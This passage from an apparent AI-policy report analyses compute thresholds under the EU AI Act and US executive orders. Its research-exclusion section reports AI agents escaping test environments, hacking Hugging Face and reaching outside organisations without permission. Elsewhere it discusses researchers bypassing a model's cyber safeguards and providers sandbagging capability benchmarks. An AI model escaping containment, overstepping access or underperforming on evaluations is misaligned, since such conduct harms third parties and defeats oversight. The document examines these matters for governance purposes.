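| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, wrong type of output | No |

The transcription model meets both parts of the test because it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and outputs text. But if transcribing speech is the only thing it does well, it doesn't perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so it isn't a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63), which overrides the test.

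The image examples don't quite fit the final test, which counts image generation only when the images are generated from text. A model that sharpens photographs generates images from other images. The Commission seems to have kept the reasoning from the draft test, which covered any model that could generate images. The outcome is the same because the model is too narrow to qualify under either test.

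The AI Office's draft suggested that the developer of a model trained only on code could rebut the presumption, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The Commission later removed this example without giving a reason and added a note that "text" includes code. The developer of a large coding model can still argue that the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose, but no longer has an official example to cite.

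The final examples also include several models above the threshold that are not GPAI models, but no model below it that is one. Models below the threshold will matter more as training methods improve and developers need less compute to produce a general model. The Commission can treat such a model as a GPAI model, but the developer has little guidance for predicting when the Commission will do so.

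### What counts as training compute

The Commission's method for counting training compute differs between the two thresholds. For the 10^23 test, a provider counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the upper tier, it counts "cumulative" training compute, which generally means all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The second total can therefore be considerably larger for the same model.

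Cumulative compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model, unless that data is publicly accessible. The developer has to count this compute even for data it discards. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, all of which counts even if the developer trains on only a tenth of the text. A developer that builds a model by combining the parameters of existing models also has to add the compute used to train those models.

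The provider can leave out:

- testing the model, including attacks meant to expose its weaknesses;
- research that helped only by teaching the staff something, such as failed experiments;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the "parent" model used in distillation, a method in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one.

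The exclusion for distillation is hard to reconcile with the general rule, because a distilled model gets much of its ability from its parent. Under the general rule, a developer that reuses another model's parameters has to count the compute used to train them. If it copies the model's behaviour by distillation instead, it has to count the compute used to run the parent to produce private training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the parent.

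Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 percent, in the provider's best judgment. In the draft, the AI Office accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5 percent. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^22 FLOP could comply with the final rule even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^23, just over the threshold. The 30 percent margin is wider than the gap between several known models and the 10^25 threshold. The provider must document its method, its assumptions and how uncertain the result is.

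### One model over its lifecycle

Developers usually refine, compress and update a model after training it, so a regulator has to decide when the result is a new model with its own paperwork. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission treats the result as a new model only if the provider does another large pretraining run.

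Under the draft guidelines, if a provider further trained its own model using more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the AI Office would have treated the result as a distinct model for the general duties. The Commission dropped that limit, so a provider can now train its own model further by any amount without creating a new one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are therefore one model under the final guidelines, as they are in Epoch AI's count.

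The same rule lets a model change substantially without becoming a new one. For example, a provider could use reinforcement learning to turn an ordinary chatbot into a far stronger reasoning model within a single lifecycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model is in the upper tier, continue to reassess its risks.

The lifecycle can also affect deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle. An update released in 2026 therefore gets the later deadline if it builds on a model that was on the market before the August 2025 cutoff, while a newly pretrained model released on the same day has to comply immediately.

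### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have developed, which means training them further for a particular use. The Commission doesn't want all of these companies to become providers, so it set an indicative rule that a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

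The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train it on 15 trillion tokens. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the upper tier and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. The lower figure applies to the model in the example because it is below 10^25 FLOP, assuming the Commission hasn't placed it in the upper tier by decision. The modifier would then become a provider after training on about 79 billion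 tokens instead of 5 trillion.

In this example, a modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute faces a limit 63 times lower. The fallback is stricter for any original model above its threshold, because a third of the threshold is less than a third of the model's actual compute. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, and makes open models easier to build on when their developers publish it.

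The draft used fixed limits for every model, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties and 3 × 10^24 for the upper tier's duties. Training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a fixed limit treats modifiers unequally. Under the lower limit, a company could have trained a billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens before becoming a provider, but the 70-billion-parameter model on only about 7 billion. Setting the limit as a share of the original model's compute removes this difference.

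A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model was in the upper tier, the modified one is presumed to be there too, and the company takes on that tier's duties. The European Commission tells developers that most fine-tuning will stay below the limit, and it describes the rule in its guidelines as mainly forward-looking. California's law instead adds the compute used for retraining to the model's running total.

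It isn't always clear who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes one through an API, the original provider may keep control of the parameters. The Commission considers control of the parameters an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the provider modified the model.

### The dispute over the research exclusion

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two companies left their test environments. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The incidents raised the question of whether the GPAI rules apply to a model that its developer is still testing.

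The AI Office had just gained its enforcement powers. By late August it had sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The AI Office's questions to developers covered security, including whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

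On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

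On the narrow reading, the Act doesn't apply to these tests. Huxiu derives this from three definitions. Article 3(63) excludes models in research or development before they are on the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means first supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity. A model that has never left the laboratory is therefore not a GPAI model and has no provider, so nobody has the duties. Article 2(8) also supports this reading because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release.

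Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reads the Act broadly and argues that it may cover models a company never releases. The Commission, in its guidelines, treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that helps run a commercial service could meet that condition. Recital 97 goes further and provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but a recital only helps to interpret the articles and can't override them.

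The Commission's concept of a lifecycle also supports the broad reading. If the tested model was an updated version of one already on sale, the two are the same model, and the test took place after its release. Upper-tier providers must also manage risks throughout the lifecycle, which begins with pretraining. Sources likewise told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

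The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, run to gather reliable data and check that a system complies with the law. An accidental escape from a laboratory test doesn't fit that definition well, even though an agent that escapes onto the internet is acting in the real world. The exception may therefore help the Commission less than it appears to.

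The narrow reading is stronger for a newly pretrained model that its developer has used only for testing. The broad reading is stronger if the developer built the model from one already on sale or was also using it to run its business. The outcome may therefore depend on facts about each model that the companies know but the AI Office must request. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

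The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tre​ats some internal uses as placing a model on the market but has no example of a model that escapes during a test. The Commission could state its position on such a case by revising the guidelines, which it has promised to review when enforcement experience or changes in technology make that necessary. The download page, dated 18 July 2025, lists no revised version.

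## The EU's "systemic risk" tier

Providers of models in the upper tier of the EU AI Act have duties beyond those that apply to every general-purpose AI model. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks in the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Open-source models in this tier are not exempt from any of the duties, including documentation.

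The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models that significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through widespread harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A provider could hardly check its model against that definition, so Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to enter the tier, both more practical.

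### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

A model enters the tier automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is a relative criterion, like the one in the White House commitments. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the required level to change as capabilities increase.

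Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is fixed, but the standard it approximates rises as the best models improve, so it becomes a less accurate proxy over time. The largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was close to the best available when Meta released it in July 2024. It is now far behind, but it is still presumed to be one of the most advanced.

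A model can also belong in the tier without reaching the compute threshold. Suppose a developer matches the best models with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model has high-impact capabilities, so it belongs in the tier. But under the guidelines, a developer currently has to notify the Commission only if it reaches the compute threshold or modifies a model already in the tier so heavily that the developer becomes a provider. This developer would have the tier's duties but wouldn't have to tell the Commission, which would have to find the model itself.

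### Designation under Annex XIII

The other route is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists three ways a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk: reach, scalability and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or carry out long tasks).

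The Commission has to consider seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces from the Act.

| Annex XIII criterion | Does it depend on training compute? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Yes, as one factor in the compute formula |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Size does, quality doesn't |
| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy | Yes |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | No |
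| (e) Test results, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | No |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach | No |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | No |

Lawmakers attached no weights to these criteria, so a provider can't calculate in advance whether its model qualifies. Under criterion (f), a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market through its reach. That presumption covers only one of the seven criteria and doesn't by itself put the model in the tier.

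The European Commission has indicated that autonomy and tool use "can be decisive" for models that run AI agents. Both come under criterion (e), so a small model could enter the tier because it works well unsupervised.

Designation for reach alone would be easier to challenge. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes a way to measure reach and considers risks, such as bias, that matter once many people use a model. But the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that the model's risks are not legally systemic, even if they affect many people. The Commission could reply that Article 51 allows designation for equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities.

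### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that its model will meet it. Companies allocate compute before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then.

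A provider whose estimate is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold has to keep counting training compute for the rest of the model's lifecycle. For example, a company might pretrain a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later plan another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the extra training will take the model past the threshold.

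The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), another study for the JRC, points out that such an early notice contains little information about risk. It recommends a first notice when the company settles its compute budget, typically three to four weeks before training, and further reports when training is complete and when the model is final.

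Erben and colleagues also examine how the Commission could detect false or missing notifications. It could compare hardware-based estimates of compute with estimates based on parameters and data, or investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Cloud companies' records could reveal large training runs, but it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to them. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

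Early notification is also relevant to the dispute over AI agents that escaped from tests. If companies must report a model before training it, at least one duty in the Act applies before release, which supports the broad reading. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that a duty to announce a planned product doesn't imply that the safety duties apply during testing.

### Rebutting the presumption

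A provider can send a rebuttal with its notification, but it bears the burden of proving that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks.

The more promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model hasn't finished training. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, the tools it is expected to use, and how much text it can handle at once. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 5 × 10^25 with the same scores.

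A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The provider can't rely on safeguards to make this argument. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, training it to refuse such requests doesn't take it out of the tier, because the Commission treats the refusals as a way of fulfilling the tier's duties.

The first argument is hard to support before training, when a provider has only forecasts, and later reinforcement learning could make the model much stronger than predicted. The Commission therefore requires a new notification if the facts behind an accepted argument change substantially.

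Sending a rebuttal doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission intends to reject it, it sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can see the file and respond. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the criterion. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, though it may still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

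Six months after a model is designated, its provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons", and can ask again six months after each refusal. Article 52 has no equivalent for models that entered the tier through the compute presumption. The provider of a model that was among the best at notification therefore has no clear procedure for removing it from the tier as it ages, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

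It is unclear whether any provider has tried to rebut the presumption. The Commission must publish a list of models in the tier, subject to trade secret protection. Article 52 doesn't require it to publish rebuttals or its decisions on them, so an unsuccessful attempt could remain private.

### How negotiators settled on 10^25

In the autumn of 2023, EU negotiators disagreed over whether to regulate these models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. The compromise gave every GPAI model light duties and reserved heavier ones for the most capable. The political agreement that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 included the 10^25 presumption.

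The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Gemini, which Google had announced two days before the agreement. Erben and colleagues likewise infer that it was meant to capture the most advanced models of the period. Negotiators appear to have identified the leading models and set the threshold below them, which supports Hooker's complaint that nobody had shown why danger should begin at 10^25.

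Recital 111 describes the compute threshold as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted over time and supplemented with tests of capability. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission amend details of a law without a new legislative process. The Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

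Article 51(3) does not specify whether updates should raise or lower the threshold. It gives two examples of reasons for an update. Algorithmic improvements support a lower threshold, and better hardware supports a higher one. Because the stated aim is to reflect the state of the art, the text fits better with a threshold that rises along with the leading models.

### Proposals to raise the threshold

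By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The French developer Mistral had a clear interest in the change, since Epoch AI estimates that its Mistral Large model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, also supported a higher threshold.

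Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. Their main reason was the Commission's limited capacity. They wanted the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and argued that 10^25 captures too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so no fixed threshold would keep the tier at that size for long. Erben and colleagues therefore also consider a moving threshold like the one Kumar and Manning tested, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. They note that a moving threshold makes planning harder for developers and gives leading laboratories a reason to time their disclosures to influence it. They lean towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body. If the compute used in the largest runs has grown fourfold a year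 since December 2023, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would now have to be about 6 × 10^26 to keep its original position relative to those runs.

They also say compute thresholds would become useless for prevention if companies kept the same pretrained models and made them much more capable through further training that needs little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. OpenAI's loss figures for 2023 to 2025 make it seem more plausible, but the figures don't show how much compute the later training used, and the EU's cumulative total would include that compute.

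LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) summarised an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. According to the note, the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold. The July 2026 amendments to the Act didn't change it either, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

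### A test based on capability

The studies on compute and reach are among six that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, released in October 2025. Outside experts wrote the studies, which don't represent the Commission's position. *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation* covers the lower tier and proposes judging a model's generality by its abilities in four areas, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, whereas the Commission's test uses 10^23 FLOP.

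For the upper tier, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would replace the compute proxy with test scores. They took results for more than 30 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. This gave each benchmark a weight:

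| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

The regulator calculates a model's total by multiplying each result, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by its weight, adding the four products and subtracting 5.25. A model has high-impact capabilities if its total reaches that of a reference model the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

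A model that scores 45, 70, 50 and 85 percent on the four tests, in the order of the table, has a total of about 0.87, which is too low for the tier. Five more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would raise its total to about 1.04 and put it in the tier.

To save effort, a provider would start with MMLU-Pro, the cheapest test, and stop if the model scored below 65 percent. A second stage would rule out models that scored below 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take the full set of tests, which could include more expensive ones that measure how well they work as agents.

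This approach captures improvements from better data and reinforcement learning that a compute figure can miss. But it needs a finished model, so it can't replace compute for the notification due before training. It also goes out of date quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that by May 2025 HumanEval was too easy to separate the leading models, and they recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months.

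A provider might also make its model score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers read the same scores. They would also forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator's score prevail if it was substantially better than the provider's using the same method. The Commission could add benchmarks like these by delegated act, but Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method would work as a legal test.

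### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The compute threshold determines which providers have to manage systemic risk, but not how dangerous a model has to be before its provider adds safeguards. To decide that, most leading developers follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act.

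Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company that signs must complete a framework for managing systemic risk within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each of these risks, the company defines its own "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though the company may add other measures, such as estimates of how likely harm is. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for instance, has written a set of tiers specifically for the Code.

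A compute figure in the law therefore leads to a capability threshold that the company writes. For example, a developer might set its first cyber tier at finding serious software flaws without human help, and test each model against that. Another could set its first tier higher and so postpone the safeguards for an equally capable model. The AI Office can see the unredacted frameworks and question such choices, but the Code has no common set of tiers to compare them with.

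In the framework, companies must also name the people responsible for managing risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they have to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

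By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to the upper tier. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code stays in the tier and has to demonstrate compliance in another way, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that follow formally adopted European standards.

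The Commission could designate models and rule on rebuttals from 2 August 2025, but its enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand information, require a provider to reduce risks and order a recall. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A provider that passes 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission risks a fine for that failure alone.

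## US federal orders: from "dual-use foundation model" to "covered frontier model"

The United States has no federal statute like the EU AI Act. Its federal thresholds have come mainly from executive orders, which are a president's instructions to government agencies and which the next president can revoke. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 relied on training compute, while Donald Trump's order of June 2026 relies on classified tests of hacking ability.

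### A capability definition with a compute trigger

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the label "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, and could be used in a wide range of contexts. The models also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

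The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that could help build a weapon met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

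A developer can't check most of this before training, so the order used different criteria for its reporting duty. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and to update them regularly. Until then, companies had to report:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

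The developer of such a model had to report to the government its training plans, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

The label and the reporting trigger could therefore cover different models. Developers had to report a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even though it didn't meet the definition, but not a dangerous model that met the definition and was trained with 5 × 10^25.

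At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models. It would need roughly 320,000 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example. Officials would thus have learned from cluster reports where a company could train a model above the threshold within about a month.

The order also used 10^26 operations as a proxy for hacking ability. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until Commerce defined those capabilities, a model counted as having them if its training used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the specified size. The order therefore applied the same threshold to several different dangers, though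 nothing in it suggests that they all begin at the same amount of compute.

### Why 10^26

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26 operations, which is part of Hooker's complaint about compute thresholds. The drafters most likely chose it because it was a round number just above the training compute of every known model. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, used about half that much. That threshold did not cover existing products, but it gave the government notice of the next generation, whose abilities nobody could yet test.

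EU negotiators, who wanted to cover the leading models already in use, settled on a figure ten times lower only six weeks later.

The federal reporting duty ended before any model known to exceed the threshold was released. xAI released Grok-3, the first such model on Epoch AI's list, in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. But companies also had to report planned training, so the government may have received some reports earlier.

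### The lower threshold for biological models

Biological sequence data includes the letters of DNA and the amino acid chains of proteins. Models trained on it use much less compute than the largest chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general threshold, including any that could help design a toxin or a virus. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for them, but not to choose 10^23 in particular.

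In June 2024, the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model that generates new proteins. The company reported that the largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is nearly eleven times the biological threshold and about a hundredth of the general one. The usual formula gives a similar total if training took a little over two passes through the 771 billion tokens in the company's dataset. One pass would take 6 × (9.8 × 10^10) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

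EvolutionaryScale also released a 1.4-billion-parameter version for anyone to download. One pass through the same data would take this model about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifteenth of the threshold. The order would therefore have covered the version that the company kept under its control but not the one that anyone could modify. That may not be a mistake, since the smaller model is much weaker and EvolutionaryScale left viral sequences out of its training data. But a compute threshold doesn't account for leaving out those sequences, which may have reduced the danger more than any change in compute.

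ESM3 also shows a problem in the drafting. A dual-use foundation model had to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", which hardly describes ESM3, since it works only with proteins. Yet the interim criteria covered "any model" above the biological threshold. A developer could have argued that the duty applied only to models that also met the definition, but then the biological threshold would have covered almost nothing.

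The word "primarily" left another gap. A company that trained a general model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of them on DNA, would have used ten times the biological threshold on biological data alone. It would still have had nothing to report, because most of the training data was not biological.

### The Commerce Department's rules

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept 10^26 as the general threshold for models. Companies would have had to report every quarter on training runs above it, including runs planned for the next six months. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Commerce had not finalized the rule by then, and the revocation removed the instruction it was based on.

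Commerce used the 10^26 threshold again in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in the last week of Biden's presidency. The rule mostly restricted exports of AI chips, but it also created a control category for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries.

The same number that had triggered a duty to report now triggered a restriction on exports. Heim and Koessler recommended compute thresholds for triggering notification and testing, which are much lighter burdens than an export licence.

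The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the administration promised a replacement without specifying its form. After that, the 10^26 figure remained mainly in state law, where California and New York had both adopted it.

### "Covered frontier model"

The next federal label came after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said it had found thousands, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June.

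*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) defines "covered frontier model" only through a procedure for designating one. Agencies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable AI models are at cyber tasks, and set "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered.

The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security are responsible for the tests. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments must consult several White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director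 of CISA and others from the Department of War.

The order is not quite clear about what the NSA director determines. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold. Developers can separately ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets the designation, but the order doesn't name the official who answers. In practice, the NSA director probably decides both.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to covered models, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will receive them early. An earlier draft allowed access up to 90 days ahead, according to Politico, and the final order reduced this to 30.

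Those 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. The public release can come later. For example, the government might receive a model on 1 March, banks and software companies on 31 March, and the public in May. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner release and the public release.

Finally, section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

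| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Dangers considered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capability |
| Working criterion | Training compute | Result of classified tests |
| Who applies it | The developer, by calculation | Government, led by the NSA director |
| When a developer can know | Before training | Once there is a model to test |
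| What the developer does | Must report to the government | May give the government early access |

The new label is narrower than the old one. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, whatever its training compute. A specialised hacking model might qualify even if it could do little else, because the order doesn't require a model to be general.

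Commentators have already given the label a different meaning from the order's. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. This criterion fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier", but it is relative to existing models and doesn't include cyber capability.

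### The export controls on two Anthropic models

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests and the framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by other means.

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's restricted model, and Fable 5 was the version available to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block help with certain cybersecurity tasks. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around them, which raised fears that attackers would do the same.

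Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they connected, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening.

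Anthropic answered that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had shown, and that defenders did such work routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

On 1 July, nineteen days after the order, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers couldn't tell what would lead to a similar order or how to get one lifted.

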